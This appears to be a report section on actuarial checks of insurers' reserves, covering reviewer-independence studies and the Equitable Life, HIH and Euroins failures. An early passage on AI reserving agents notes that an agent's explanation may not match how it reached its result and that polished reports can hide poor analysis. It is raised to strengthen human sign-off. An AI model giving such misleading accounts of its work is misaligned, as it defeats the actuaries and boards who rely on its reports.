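EIOPA's guidance suggests two difficulties with the actuarial function. The function's opinion covers the overall underwriting policy, not each contract, whereas the AI Act addresses what a system does to individual customers. An actuary could correctly report that an insurer's health premiums are sufficient in total while its AI system overcharges people with a particular illness. The guidance on independent validation is also a reason not to let an actuary sign off a pricing system that they built.

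The association also wanted confirmation that using AI for one early step, such as sorting claims data into groups, would not make a whole process high-risk if a transparent method under human supervision produces the price. This is sensible when the early step is minor. But the grouping of claims can matter a great deal, as the example of windscreen and injury claims showed, and bad groups will make the price wrong even if the calculation that follows is transparent.

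Insurers have begun to use AI agents to calculate reserves. These agents can choose a method, run the calculation and write the report with little human help. *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026) argues that an actuary reviewing such work can end up approving it without properly checking it. When actuaries rely on a colleague, professional standards assume that the colleague can explain a judgement, makes familiar kinds of mistakes and has the same professional duties. An AI agent has no professional duties, its mistakes may be unfamiliar, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result. Its reports will read well even when the analysis is poor, so an actuary who is used to judging work partly by how well it is written will trust them too much, and more so after a long run of reports without visible errors.

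The paper proposes three conditions for a meaningful signature. First, someone must be able to rerun the €55.1 million calculation on the same data and get the same figure. Second, the insurer must be able to trace each important judgement, so that the actuary knows who or what chose the third-year factor of 1.1. Third, the actuary must have a practical opportunity to replace that factor with 1.15 before issuing the opinion. This last condition is the hardest to meet when an agent produces a long report the day before the board meets.

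The paper reports no systematic data to support this argument, and its author builds and operates actuarial AI tools, which brings practical knowledge but also an interest in how the profession regulates them. Still, the supervisors' reviews make the worry more plausible. Before AI agents arrived, some actuaries failed to show that they had checked their inputs or to explain why they had chosen their assumptions. If they review an agent's work in the same way, their signatures will be poor evidence of human oversight.

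Supervisors have started to consider the use of AI. Truran and Khan warn that AI can worsen existing problems, including inaccurate data and reliance on outside suppliers. In its 2026 consultation, the Central Bank of Ireland asked how to prepare its system of outside actuarial reviews for new technology, according to William Fry. One way to test whether sign-off works would be to plant errors, such as a missing €2 million of payments, in reserve reports written by AI agents and count how many the signing actuaries catch.

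## Statistical studies of outside checks and reserve accuracy

Testing whether checked reserves are more accurate requires comparing insurers' estimates with what the claims later cost. Researchers have done this for decades, mostly with US data. Nearly every recent US insurer they studied had some kind of reviewer, so the results are more informative about who should check reserves than about whether checking helps at all.

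### How researchers measure reserve error

Reserve error is an insurer's first estimate of its total claims minus a re-estimate of the same claims, usually made five years later. Payments the insurer had already made appear in both totals and cancel out, so the difference is the error in the reserves. A positive error means the insurer set aside too much. Most studies divide the error by the insurer's assets to compare large and small companies.

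The insurer in the worked reserve example estimated at the end of 2025 that its claims from 2023 to 2025 would cost €320.1 million in total. If claims inflation raises the payments in 2026 and 2027, the total becomes €331.7 million, and the reserve error is 320.1 − 331.7 = −€11.6 million. That is −5.8% of assets if the insurer has assets of €200 million, but would be only −2.9% for an insurer with the same claims and the same estimate but twice the assets. The error as a percentage of assets therefore shows how much the error matters to the company, but is a poorer guide to the actuaries' skill.

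Some researchers subtract only what the insurer has paid after five years, rather than its re-estimate. Veprauskaite and Adams (2018), in *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves*, applied both definitions to British insurers and found average over-reserving of 1.4% of assets using the re-estimate and 2% using payments alone. An insurer that is still too optimistic after five years will look accurate if researchers rely on its own re-estimate, while one that settles claims slowly will look over-reserved if they count only payments. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, tested several earlier explanations of reserve errors together and found that many prior results depended on the definition.

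A reserve error also does not prove that the work was bad, because some causes affect the whole industry. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, calculated that US insurers' reserves were too low by an average of 3.5% of assets for 2001 and too high by the same amount for 2007. Studies therefore usually compare insurers in the same year.

### The US statement of actuarial opinion

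Researchers favour US property and casualty insurers because these insurers must publish a table in each annual statement showing their original estimates of claims costs and every later revision, going back ten years. Weiss and colleagues give Nationwide Mutual as an example. At the end of 2006, the insurer estimated the total cost of the claims in its table at $35.86 billion. Five years later it had lowered the estimate to $35.69 billion, so it had over-reserved by $170 million, or about 0.5%.

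US insurers must also file a statement of actuarial opinion, signed by an appointed actuary. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Opinions in Property/Casualty Insurance* (2017), a primary purpose of the statement is to give the actuary's opinion on whether the reserves on the balance sheet are reasonable. State law imposes the duty. The Alabama Administrative Code (2009), for example, requires the opinion every year from each property and casualty insurer authorised to do business in the state. Under guidance from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, the regulators' analysts should examine, among other things, how the actuary's own estimates relate to the amounts the company booked.

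The appointed actuary may be an employee of the insurer. According to Weiss and colleagues, the NAIC discussed requiring independence, but its final rule only made insurers disclose the actuary's relationship with the company. In-house actuaries certified about 60% of US reserves by value between 1999 and 2010. When an employee certifies the reserves, a 1992 accounting standard requires an additional outside review. So when studies compare in-house with outside actuaries, the reserves in both groups have had some outside scrutiny.

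### Why weak insurers set reserves too low

Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, tested the idea that managers have more reason to underestimate claims when their company is in trouble. After allowing for economic factors outside managers' control, Petroni found that weak insurers biased their reserves downward relative to other insurers.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in other countries. *Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry* reports it for 1993 to 1995, using errors measured after two years. In Britain, Veprauskaite and Adams studied 151 insurers from 1991 to 2005 and also found that weak ones underestimated their reserves. But insurers whose claims liabilities came to around 90% of their assets tended to over-reserve. Veprauskaite and Adams attribute this to the regulator,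 which could require a fragile insurer to raise more capital or set aside more money. If they are right, outside pressure can correct optimistic reserves, although their data do not show which insurers the regulator pressured.

Dishonesty is only one possible reason that weak insurers under-reserve more than others. An insurer that honestly underestimates its claims will charge too little and may become weak as a result. Grace and Leverty found strong evidence of the pattern, but their results cast doubt on the view that insurers manipulate reserves to escape solvency monitoring. They did find that insurers raised reserves to reduce taxes and to offset the effect of regulators holding prices down. An independent reviewer is a good remedy when managers want a low figure, but correcting an honest mistake requires better data or a different method, which an outsider may not have.

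Brown's *Variability of Loss Reserves* covers reserves that 169 insurers in Canada set between 1975 and 1986. The year and the insurer's size and ownership explained 10.7% of the variation in reserve errors, and the identity of the company explained another 29.8%. Some companies therefore set reserves too high year after year, and others too low. Brown suggests that more independent reserve specialists could reduce the variability by about 40%. This is close to the total share that these factors explain, so Brown seems to assume that independence would remove all of that variation, including industry-wide swings. Brown did not compare independent specialists with others, and the persistent errors probably come partly from lasting differences in the kind of business each company wrote.

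### Outside auditors, actuaries and examiners

Gaver and Paterson (2001), in *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management*, examined the reserves that 465 US insurers set in 1993 to see whether the choice of auditor and actuary made a difference. Under-reserving by weak insurers essentially disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the six largest accounting firms (the Big Six). Actuaries from other firms had less effect. Gaver and Paterson suggest that Big Six actuaries insisted on higher reserves because they were more aware of the auditor's legal liability. If so, an outside reviewer is more effective when a bad estimate could cost the reviewer's own firm money.

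*The impact of monitor choice on insurer loss reserves* (Bisco, McCullough and colleagues, 2023) was less favourable to such pairs. Reserve error was lower when a large accounting firm was the auditor, but higher when the auditor and the actuary came from the same large firm. The two studies may be compatible. Reviewers who insist on generous reserves can end under-reserving at weak insurers and still make estimates less accurate overall, because overestimates are also errors. Alternatively, the higher error may arise because auditors are reluctant to challenge colleagues from their own firm.

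State regulators also conduct mandatory examinations of insurers. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes research by Bisco, Booker and Reddic, who found that insurers report more conservative reserves after these examinations. Because insurers can't decline them, the result is less likely to be explained by cautious companies seeking out strict reviewers. But more conservative reserves are just higher reserves, which are more accurate if the insurer had set aside too little and less accurate if it had already set aside too much.

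Reinsurers have reason to watch an insurer's claims because they pay part of them. Veprauskaite and Adams found smaller reserve errors at British insurers that bought more reinsurance, and they give monitoring by the reinsurer as one explanation. They also mention a simpler one, that an insurer that passes on more of its risk has less left to misjudge. They expected reinsurers to monitor more closely under proportional contracts, where the reinsurer shares in every claim. But these contracts made no significant difference to accuracy, which weakens the monitoring explanation.

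### In-house and outside actuaries

Weiss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of in-house and outside actuaries, using 7,455 annual observations of US insurers from 1999 to 2010. They classified an insurer as weak if it failed at least four of the twelve financial ratio tests that regulators use to select companies for closer scrutiny. They matched each of 1,411 observations of insurers that used an in-house actuary to a similar observation of an insurer that used an outside one, based on features such as size, growth and type of business.

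The table covers insurers without publicly traded shares. It shows how much their reserve error, as a percentage of assets, changed with an in-house actuary. A negative number means lower reserves relative to the eventual cost.

| Insurers | Full sample | Matched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| Healthy | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| All | 0.0 | −0.5 |

A weak insurer with $100 million of assets and an in-house actuary would therefore have reserves about $3 million lower than a matched insurer with an outside actuary. This difference is large compared with the average shortfall at weak insurers in the matched sample, which was 6.6% of assets. The effect was tiny at healthy insurers, and may even have made their reserves more accurate, because they tended to set aside too much. Combining the two groups in the full sample hid the effect completely.

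The figure of −3.0 rests on fewer than 200 observations, because only about 30% of the 573 matched observations of weak insurers came from companies without publicly traded shares. At weak insurers with publicly traded shares, the matched sample showed no significant difference between in-house and outside actuaries. Weiss and colleagues think scrutiny by investors may restrain managers at these companies.

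Weiss and colleagues also looked at the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened financial reporting by publicly traded companies. Their results are mixed on whether legal pressure works better on outside actuaries than on in-house ones. In the matched sample, weak insurers with outside actuaries under-reserved less after the Act, and those with in-house actuaries did not change significantly. In the full sample, reserves rose by about 3% of assets in both groups. They cite Ma and Pope (2020), who found that the Act had no effect on the accuracy of publicly traded insurers' reserves.

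*Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) used data from 2007 to 2014 to compare in-house actuaries who were also company officers with those who were not. Officers help to run the company, and their pay usually depends more on its results. Both groups over-reserved on average, officers by less than half as much (1.02 against 2.19). This lower average does not show that officers were more accurate, because they also had fewer errors of zero and more cases of under-reserving. Their reserves varied with the company's incentives to reduce taxes and manage earnings, which Kamiya and Milidonis take as evidence that managers' interests outweighed the actuary's independence.

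Other results are harder to reconcile. Bisco and colleagues found larger reserve errors at insurers with in-house actuaries, though the difference was smaller when the actuary was an officer. Weiss and colleagues report that Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012) found no significant link in Canada between in-house actuaries and the size of errors in either direction. A study that ignores direction could miss the pattern in the United States, where both weak and healthy insurers with in-house actuaries tend to hold lower reserves. This increases the error at weak insurers but may reduce it at healthy ones.

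### Insurers choose their reviewers

Insurers pick their own reviewers, which is a problem for all the comparisons of auditors and actuaries. Suppose half of a group of weak insurers have managers determined to keep reserves low, and these companies under-reserve by 6% of assets. The other half under-reserve by 2%. If the first half all use in-house actuaries and the second half all hire outsiders, a study will find a gap of four percentage points even if no actuary has changed any figures. Reviewers also choose their clients. A large accounting firm that fears lawsuits may turn away a weak insurer that insists on low reserves, which could explain part of Gaver and Paterson's result.

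Matching removes only differences that researchers can observe. Weiss and colleagues could compare insurers of similar size and growth, but had no measure of how much the managers wanted a low figure. Even after matching, the insurers with in-house actuaries were somewhat larger. Bisco and colleagues instead used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how insurers choose their auditor and actuary and then corrects the analysis of reserve errors for that choice. The correction is most convincing when it uses a factor that affects the choice of reviewer but is otherwise unrelated to reserves, and such factors are hard to find.

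The samples also leave out some of the worst errors. Measuring a five-year error requires a re-estimate five years later, so an insurer that collapses after three years may never enter the data. Weiss and colleagues, following earlier studies, also dropped 177 observations in which the original estimate differed from the revised one by more than 50%. This keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the averages, but a good check would have helped policyholders most in those cases.

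### Evidence on the 2016 European rule

None of these studies isolates the effect of the actuarial function that Solvency II introduced in 2016. The British data end in 2005, and the other studies concern countries outside the EU.

The American results apply only partly to the Solvency II actuarial function. The US opinion addresses only part of what Article 48 covers, and reserve errors can't show whether the function's opinions on underwriting and reinsurance led to better prices or contracts. The US opinion also goes to the regulator, so it resembles Ireland's signed opinion more than the EU report to the board. The evidence is most useful for deciding whether the reviewer should be an insider, and it supports outside review most strongly at financially weak insurers without publicly traded shares. Under Ireland's rules, some of these insurers may have outside reviews rarely or not at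 all.

The effect of the 2016 rule is hard to measure because new valuation and capital rules took effect at the same time. A comparison of errors before and after 2016 would also capture the effects of those rules, inflation and other shocks. Researchers would need a comparison group, perhaps non-life insurers in a country that already had a similar requirement. If the average size of errors fell from 6% to 4% of assets where the function was new, and from 5% to 4.5% where it was not, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that errors in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

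Such a study would need each insurer's original estimates, later re-estimates and payments for several years before and after 2016, all undiscounted so that changes in interest rates would not be mistaken for errors. The older British returns contained up to ten years of this information. Researchers would also need to know when each insurer set up its function and who calculated and validated the reserves. The 2014 survey of British actuaries suggests that some insurers set up the function earlier than others, but those insurers may already have been better run.

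A more direct test would compare the figure management first proposed, the actuary's own estimate and the eventual cost. If the actuary's estimate was usually closer to the cost, and management moved its figure towards the actuary's before the board approved the reserves, the function made the reserves more accurate. Supervisors could collect the first two figures every year.

Researchers could also study the rule that different people must run the four key functions, which applies from January 2027. They could compare insurers just below the size limits for the small-insurer exemption with similar ones just above them. The first five-year errors, for reserves set at the end of 2027, will be available after the end of 2032.

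## Insurer failures involving misjudged liabilities or reinsurance

Insurers that collapse soon after setting their reserves tend to drop out of the statistical studies. Official inquiries fill part of this gap. Investigators can demand internal papers and question witnesses to find out what an actuary knew, whom the actuary told and what those people did about it, none of which shows in a reserve error measured five years later.

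A check on reserves can fail in three ways. The reviewer may accept a wrong estimate without realising it, may give a correct warning that the board or the supervisor ignores, or may know of a problem and keep quiet. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another. For example, a second calculation can expose a wrong estimate, but it will not help if the directors have already disregarded the right figure.

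### Equitable Life's guaranteed annuities

Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, meaning its policyholders owned it. Until 1988 it sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate, the yearly income a customer would receive for each pound of savings at retirement. In *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004), Penrose investigated why the company lacked the money to honour these guarantees.

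A hypothetical customer retires with £100,000, of which £60,000 is due under the policy and £40,000 is a terminal bonus, which the company adds at its discretion. The guaranteed rate is 10% a year, but interest rates have fallen and the market rate is now 7%. Equitable cut the terminal bonus of customers who used the guarantee. Here it would cut the bonus by £30,000, so the customer would get 10% of £70,000, or £7,000 a year. The full £100,000 would have bought the same income at the market rate, so the guarantee would cost the company nothing.

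In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against this practice. The customer in the example could now claim £10,000 a year, which would cost about £143,000 to provide at market rates. Equitable had no shareholders to absorb such losses, so its other policyholders bore them, and the company stopped taking new business later that year.

EMAG's *Media stories*, a press archive kept by a campaign group for policyholders, includes a report that Equitable put its exposure at £50 million before the test case and at more than £1.5 billion after losing it. The first figure was reasonable only if the company was almost certain to win. Under Solvency II, the best estimate would have to include the chance of losing. Even a 10% chance would have raised the expected cost to £195 million, nearly four times Equitable's first figure.

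The directors had little opportunity to question the legal assumption because they did not know about it for years. Roy Ranson became the appointed actuary in 1982 and was also chief executive from 1991 to 1997. According to the government's statement to Parliament on 8 March 2004 (Hansard), Penrose found that Ranson did not tell the board about management's decisions between 1983 and 1993 to recover the cost of the guarantees from terminal bonuses. The board learned of the policy in 1993, and policyholders learned of it in 1995. The non-executive directors relied entirely on Ranson for actuarial advice and had little influence over how he ran the actuarial side of the company.

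Other actuaries at Equitable saw parts of the problem. In late 1993, Andrew Soundy of the actuarial projects department discussed falling interest rates with a senior colleague and learned how the company planned to deal with the guarantees. Soundy then approached Ranson, who was both chief executive and appointed actuary, the two people a worried actuary would normally turn to. In April 1998, after Ranson had left, the head of the actuarial projects department wrote an internal paper that noted the risk of a general conflict with the customers who held guarantees.

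The main problem at Equitable was therefore that a warning was never given, and an estimate that left out a legal risk made this worse. The obvious safeguard is to bar one person from holding both posts, as the amended Solvency II will do at larger insurers. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman criticised the regulators for letting one person hold both at Equitable for more than six years, and called their approach before July 1998 "passive, reactive, and complacent".

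But Ranson's silence began in 1983, eight years before he became chief executive. A separate chief executive might have asked harder questions after 1991, but the board would still have had only one source of actuarial advice. An outside actuary who reported to the directors on the guarantees could have given them a second source from the start.

Christopher Headdon, the appointed actuary from 1997 to 2000, argued in *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions* that Penrose's report was unbalanced and that the House of Lords ruling caused the crisis. The ruling did turn a possible cost into a certain one. But a board that had known about the policy in the 1980s, when the guarantees were still cheap, could have taken legal advice or set money aside in case the courts disagreed. After the policyholders had lost their money, the actuarial profession's disciplinary tribunal admonished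 Headdon for misconduct on two of three charges.

### HIH's outside actuary

HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it collapsed in March 2001 with debts of about A$5.3 billion, according to The Independent's *Commission calls for criminal charges in HIH scandal*. A Royal Commission under Justice Neville Owen investigated for 18 months. The Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003), the government's announcement of the findings, attributes the collapse mainly to HIH's failure to provide properly for future claims, a failure that Owen blamed essentially on mismanagement.

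HIH charged too little for its policies and set aside too little for the resulting claims, especially those that take many years to settle. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* explains that the company had to pay old claims out of current income, in an unsustainable spiral. HIH could keep doing this only while enough new premiums came in.

A joint venture with the insurer Allianz, which began on 1 January 2001, cut off some of this money. According to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*, HIH's share of the premiums went into a trust, and the partners could withdraw surplus cash only after an actuarial assessment confirmed that the trust held more than the required reserves. The first assessment was due in May, but HIH needed cash for old claims before then. It went into provisional liquidation on 15 March. Seventeen days earlier, it still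 had a credit rating of BBB–, the lowest investment grade.

In this venture, nobody could withdraw the money without the actuary's assessment, a power that the Solvency II actuarial function lacks. This requirement protected the venture's own customers but not people with older claims against HIH. A similar requirement for HIH's dividends or acquisitions in the mid-1990s might have exposed the shortfall while it was still small.

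HIH commissioned actuarial estimates of its reserves from an outside consultant, David Slee. The Australian Insurance Law Association's *Conference issue 2014* (2014) reports a talk in which Tony McGrath, one of HIH's liquidators, described Slee as "almost an employee" who got 70% of his work from HIH. An employed actuary who falls out with managers loses one job and can look for another, but Slee risked losing most of his business.

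This complicates the American finding that weak insurers with outside actuaries set aside more than those with in-house ones. A study that classified actuaries by employer would have counted Slee as an outsider. The Irish rules on peer reviewers address the problem more directly by requiring the board to consider what other services the reviewer sells to the insurer. But that rule depends on a board that wants an independent answer. HIH's board lacked independence, according to the same report, and the company had a dominating chief executive, Ray Williams.

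HIH added to the danger by booking the actuary's central estimate with no margin above it. A central estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so HIH's reserves would often have been too low even if Slee's work had been unbiased. In 1998 HIH also bought FAI, an insurer that had chronically under-reserved its liability business and that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) had long regarded as a problem. The liquidators put the resulting deficiency at A$4.5 billion.

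HIH failed mainly because its estimate of the reserves it needed was wrong and nobody with enough independence tested it. The Royal Commission found that APRA did not cause the collapse, but failed to recognise how serious the situation was, or to question the information HIH supplied, until it was too late. The safeguard most likely to have helped was a recalculation of the reserves by an actuary who had no other business with the company, with the results sent to both APRA and the board.

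In July 2002, before the Commission had finished, Australia began requiring general insurers to appoint an actuary who reports on their liabilities to the board, and to hold reserves with at least a 75% chance of being sufficient. The actuary can therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive, and insurers can no longer book a central estimate without a margin, as HIH did. The Commission recommended replacing APRA's non-executive board with a group of full-time executives, and referred 56 possible breaches of the law to the authorities.

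### Three years of warnings about Euroins Romania

Euroins Romania was subject to Solvency II when it failed, so it had to have an actuarial function. It sold mainly compulsory motor liability insurance. Ghetu (2025), in *EUROINS Romania's bankruptcy appeal rejected*, reports that it held 27% of that market in March 2023 and that more than two million of its policies were still active when bankruptcy proceedings began. Romania's Financial Supervisory Authority (ASF) withdrew the insurer's licence on 17 March 2023.

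The ASF had first found undervalued reserves at Euroins three years earlier. *Sinteza deciziilor luate de Consiliul Autorității de Supraveghere Financiară* (2023), the ASF's summary of its decisions on the company, begins in February 2020, when the ASF fined Euroins and ordered it to review all its open claim files by the end of the year. Inspectors found problems with the reserves again in September 2020, December 2021 and November 2022. According to Ghetu, the ASF imposed 26 sanctions in all, with fines of more than 16 million lei (about €3 million).

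In the same period, the ASF and EIOPA organised a check of every major Romanian insurer by outside auditors. ASF's *Insurance Balance Sheet Review Of the Romanian Insurance Sector* (2021) explains how they tried to keep the auditors independent. Each insurer chose its own auditor from an approved list and paid it, but the ASF could override the choice. A firm could not review an insurer it had audited in the previous five years.

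Auditors found that Euroins had a deficit of 596 million lei at the end of June 2020, instead of the reported surplus of 170 million. Higher technical provisions accounted for 428 million of the difference, or 56%. Some of that increase came from modelling vehicle damage separately from bodily injuries, which had been grouped together like the windscreen and injury claims in the earlier example. The auditors also decided that one reinsurance contract was not reinsurance in substance. They called for improvements to the actuarial function and for formal controls over data, methods and assumptions. Euroins raised more capital after June 2020, which reduced the deficit.

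Euroins's auditor also gave a warning. The company filed its annual accounts in August 2022, four months late, with a qualified audit opinion. The auditor had not obtained enough evidence to confirm that Euroins met its solvency requirements, and could not work out how large the necessary corrections were.

Neither the ASF's summary nor the Balance Sheet Review records what the head of the actuarial function told the directors. The function may have warned them and been ignored, or may have approved the figures. Euroins's board did receive several warnings from outside, and the company still failed to meet its capital requirement.

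### The dispute over Euroins's reserves

On 30 January 2023 the ASF asked EIOPA for its view of how Euroins calculated its best estimate and of a complicated reinsurance contract. EIOPA finished its report on 28 March, 11 days after the ASF withdrew Euroins's licence, so the report's conclusions could not have been the reason for the withdrawal. EIOPA (2026) published the report three years later.

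Insurance Business' *EIOPA report puts Euroins shortfall at up to €581 million* reports that EIOPA estimated Euroins's motor liability reserves were €550 million to €581 million too low in September 2022. To stay impartial, EIOPA worked without the ASF's inspection report and used the data that Euroins had sent to the ASF, so its estimate was independent of the ASF's judgement but still depended on Euroins's records.

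The company's investors disagreed. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had bought a minority stake in the parent company, Euroins Insurance Group, in October 2021. In early 2023, the EBRD and the group's board commissioned an analysis from an actuarial firm. The EBRD said the result gave it no reason to revise its view that Euroins was financially strong.

| Assessment | Figures from | Result |
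|---|---|---|
| Balance Sheet Review | June 2020 | Technical provisions 428 million lei too low |
| ASF inspections | 2022 | Reserves 605 million lei (about €120 million) too low; 2.19 billion lei needed to meet the Solvency Capital Requirement |
| EIOPA | September 2022 | Motor liability reserves €550 million to €581 million too low |
| Analysis for the group and the EBRD | Early 2023 | No basis to revise the EBRD's favourable view |

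EIOPA's figure is more than four times the ASF's reserve deficit. The two are not fully comparable, because the ASF listed reinsurance faults separately, but such a wide gap means neither number is precise.

Insurance Business identifies two possible weaknesses in EIOPA's estimate. Euroins had cut its average settlement time from 35 days in 2021 to about seven by early 2023, which reduced the penalties that Romanian insurers owe for late payment. EIOPA's data did not reflect this change, which might have saved tens of millions of euros. EIOPA also followed the ASF in no longer recognising some reinsurance contracts, which may have lowered the value of the company's assets by €250 million to €300 million. If both criticisms are right, and faster settlement saved as much as €90 million, a shortfall of about €160 million would remain even on EIOPA's lower figure.

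According to the same article, the ASF and EIOPA had reviewed and accepted Euroins's reinsurance contracts in 2021. The Balance Sheet Review contradicts this for at least one contract. Euroins signed a new contract after the review's cut-off date, so the claim may be about that one.

The EBRD's evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the bank and the parent company had money at stake and because having no basis to revise a favourable view is a more cautious claim than saying that the reserves were sufficient. Assen Hristov, chairman of Eurohold, which controls the group, made a stronger claim at a press conference. Stiripesurse.ro's *Euroins has enough assets to make payments in the next three weeks* quotes Hristov as saying that the company was "fully covered" even if its reserves had to rise, because its new reinsurance contract had been in effect since 1 January. On this argument,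 Euroins could be solvent even if its reserves were too low, as long as the reinsurer paid.

Later claim payments could settle much of the dispute. Insurance Business reports that claims paid by Romania's guarantee fund have come closer to the company's projections than to EIOPA's, but gives no figures. XPRIMM's *ROMANIA* (2025) gives a combined cost of 2.6 billion lei for the failures of Euroins and another motor insurer, City Insurance, but no separate figure for Euroins. If the fund published its payments on Euroins claims by year of accident, anyone could compare them with the estimates in the table.

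The reserves were probably too low, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The ASF, EIOPA and the auditors, a private firm that Euroins had chosen, all found that it was large. The courts have upheld the bankruptcy, most recently in February 2025, but a finding of insolvency does not establish which estimate of the reserves was right.

### Reinsurance that ended when the supervisor stepped in

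The contract Hristov relied on was with EIG Re, a reinsurer in Euroins's own group. The ASF learned of the contract from a press release in February 2023. EIG Re took on 97% of the cost of claims from before 2023 and 87% for claims from 2023. In return, Euroins owed EIG Re about 1.58 billion lei, made up of 855 million in liquid assets and 732 million that Euroins expected to recover from other reinsurers.

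According to the ASF, the contract released one party from its obligations if a regulator placed the other under any form of administration. If Euroins had to stop selling a class of insurance, the reinsurer was free of its obligations and kept all the premiums. The ASF concluded that the contract did not restore Euroins's solvency.

Eurohold accused the ASF of a "hostile takeover" of the company's assets. In Stiripesurse.ro's *Eurohold says supervisory authority decision on Euroins represents hostile takeover*, Eurohold pointed out that in the previous two months the ASF had approved an injection of capital and accepted the EBRD as a shareholder. These approvals make the ASF look inconsistent, but they do not refute its objection to the contract. The EBRD's own statement supports that objection, because it reports that withdrawing the licence triggered clauses that in effect eliminated much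 of the reinsurance cover.

This contract could end when the insurer was in trouble, which is when policyholders most need reinsurance. It also left the risk inside the group until Euroins could pass it to international reinsurers, which Euroins planned to do within a month. The actuarial function's opinion on reinsurance must address cover under stress, so if the function had written one before the signing, it should have warned the directors about both points. But the rules do not require an opinion on each new contract, and an annual one could have come months after the signing.

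The liquidator's suit to annul the reinsurance contract continues. In August 2026, a Bucharest court refused to recognise a Sofia arbitration award that the Bulgarian group wanted to enforce, according to Curierul Național's *CITR obține două decizii importante în dosarul Euroins România* (2026).

The outside checks on Euroins found problems but took a long time to have any effect. The Balance Sheet Review used figures from June 2020 and came out 18 months later, and the ASF withdrew the licence 15 months after that. The most useful safeguard would have been a deadline for action, such as a ban on new policies if the company could not close the gap within a few months of an independent recalculation. Euroins would then have had fewer customers when it failed.

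The reviewers could also have been more open. According to *Euroins v EIOPA* (2023), a decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Supervisory Authorities, EIOPA did not disclose its report or preparatory work to Euroins, and agreed to share the report only on 16 May 2023. The Bulgarian supervisor and Euroins had both asked for a review by independent actuaries instead. The Board of Appeal dismissed Euroins's appeal because the report had no binding legal effect, and left the company to contest the findings in national courts. The secrecy still made the technical work worse, because Euroins's staff could have told EIOPA about the faster settlement of claims before it finished its estimate.

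### How often low reserves cause failures

EIOPA keeps a database of insurer failures and near misses. A near miss is a case in which the supervisor had to intervene but the insurer stayed in business. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) draws on 219 cases in 31 European countries between 1999 and 2020.

An earlier report, EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018), looked at causes. According to *Poor governance is top factor in insurer failures*, weak governance and internal control was the most common primary cause at large insurers, accounting for 14% of cases. Problems with the competence of managers and staff came next, along with underestimated reserves, which were therefore the primary cause in no more than 14% of these cases. No single cause explained most of the failures.

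This figure probably understates how often low reserves contribute, because it counts only one primary cause per failure, and the choice of cause can be arbitrary. The Royal Commission named under-provisioning as the primary reason for HIH's collapse and attributed the under-provisioning to mismanagement, so HIH could count as a failure of reserving, governance or competence. At Equitable Life, the board did not know the cost of the guarantees because of governance failings, so a researcher could reasonably classify that failure under reserving or governance.

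The remedies supervisors chose also suggest that low reserves were common. According to EIOPA, their usual measures to help a troubled insurer recover included requiring it to raise its technical provisions. They would have little reason to require this if its reserves were already adequate.

### Errors that never reach an inquiry

Governments order inquiries when an insurer fails and many people lose money. If an actuary persuades managers to correct a low estimate before the board sees it, the public doesn't hear about it, and often the supervisor doesn't either. Studying only failures therefore makes every kind of check look bad.

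The invented figures below compare a good actuarial check with a poor one. In both cases, 100 insurers seriously underestimate their reserves, and one in four uncorrected errors leads to the insurer's failure.

| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Serious underestimates | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that the actuary corrects early | 80 | 20 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 20 | 80 |
| Failures | 5 | 20 |
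| Failures in which the check did not work | 5 | 20 |

The good check prevents 15 failures, but investigators who looked only at failed insurers would find in both cases that the check had failed every time. They would need to know how many errors the actuaries had corrected to see the difference. EIOPA's near misses help a little, but they too include only insurers whose trouble was serious enough for the supervisor to notice.

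Hindsight also makes the 1998 paper about Equitable's guarantees look prophetic, because the company lost in court two years later. Large insurers produce many papers about risks that come to nothing, and nobody goes back to count them. A director who acted on every such paper would waste a lot of money, so a board was not always clearly wrong to ignore a warning.

These biases matter less for studying how a check fails, because that depends on evidence about particular people and decisions. Penrose could show that Ranson kept information from the board without knowing how often other actuaries did the same. To study how often checks succeed, supervisors could ask each actuarial function to log the errors it finds in draft estimates and the amount of each correction. Supervisors could then publish the totals without naming the insurers.

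## Audits and trials that tested AI evaluations

Several checks published in 2026 looked for faults in AI evaluations, covering coding, hacking, biology and one developer's overall argument about risk. All of them concern validity, which is whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. For example, a model may answer 90% of exam questions correctly and still be unable to do the job the exam is for.

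### Broken problems in a coding benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which testers compare models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a fault reported in one of 12 publicly available software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the original repair, and writes its own repair. It passes only if the repaired code then succeeds on every one of a set of automatic tests that the model cannot see.

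OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and unsuitable ones had been filtered out. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and already knew that many of the original tests were too specific. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore checked whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark, and published the results in February 2026 as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

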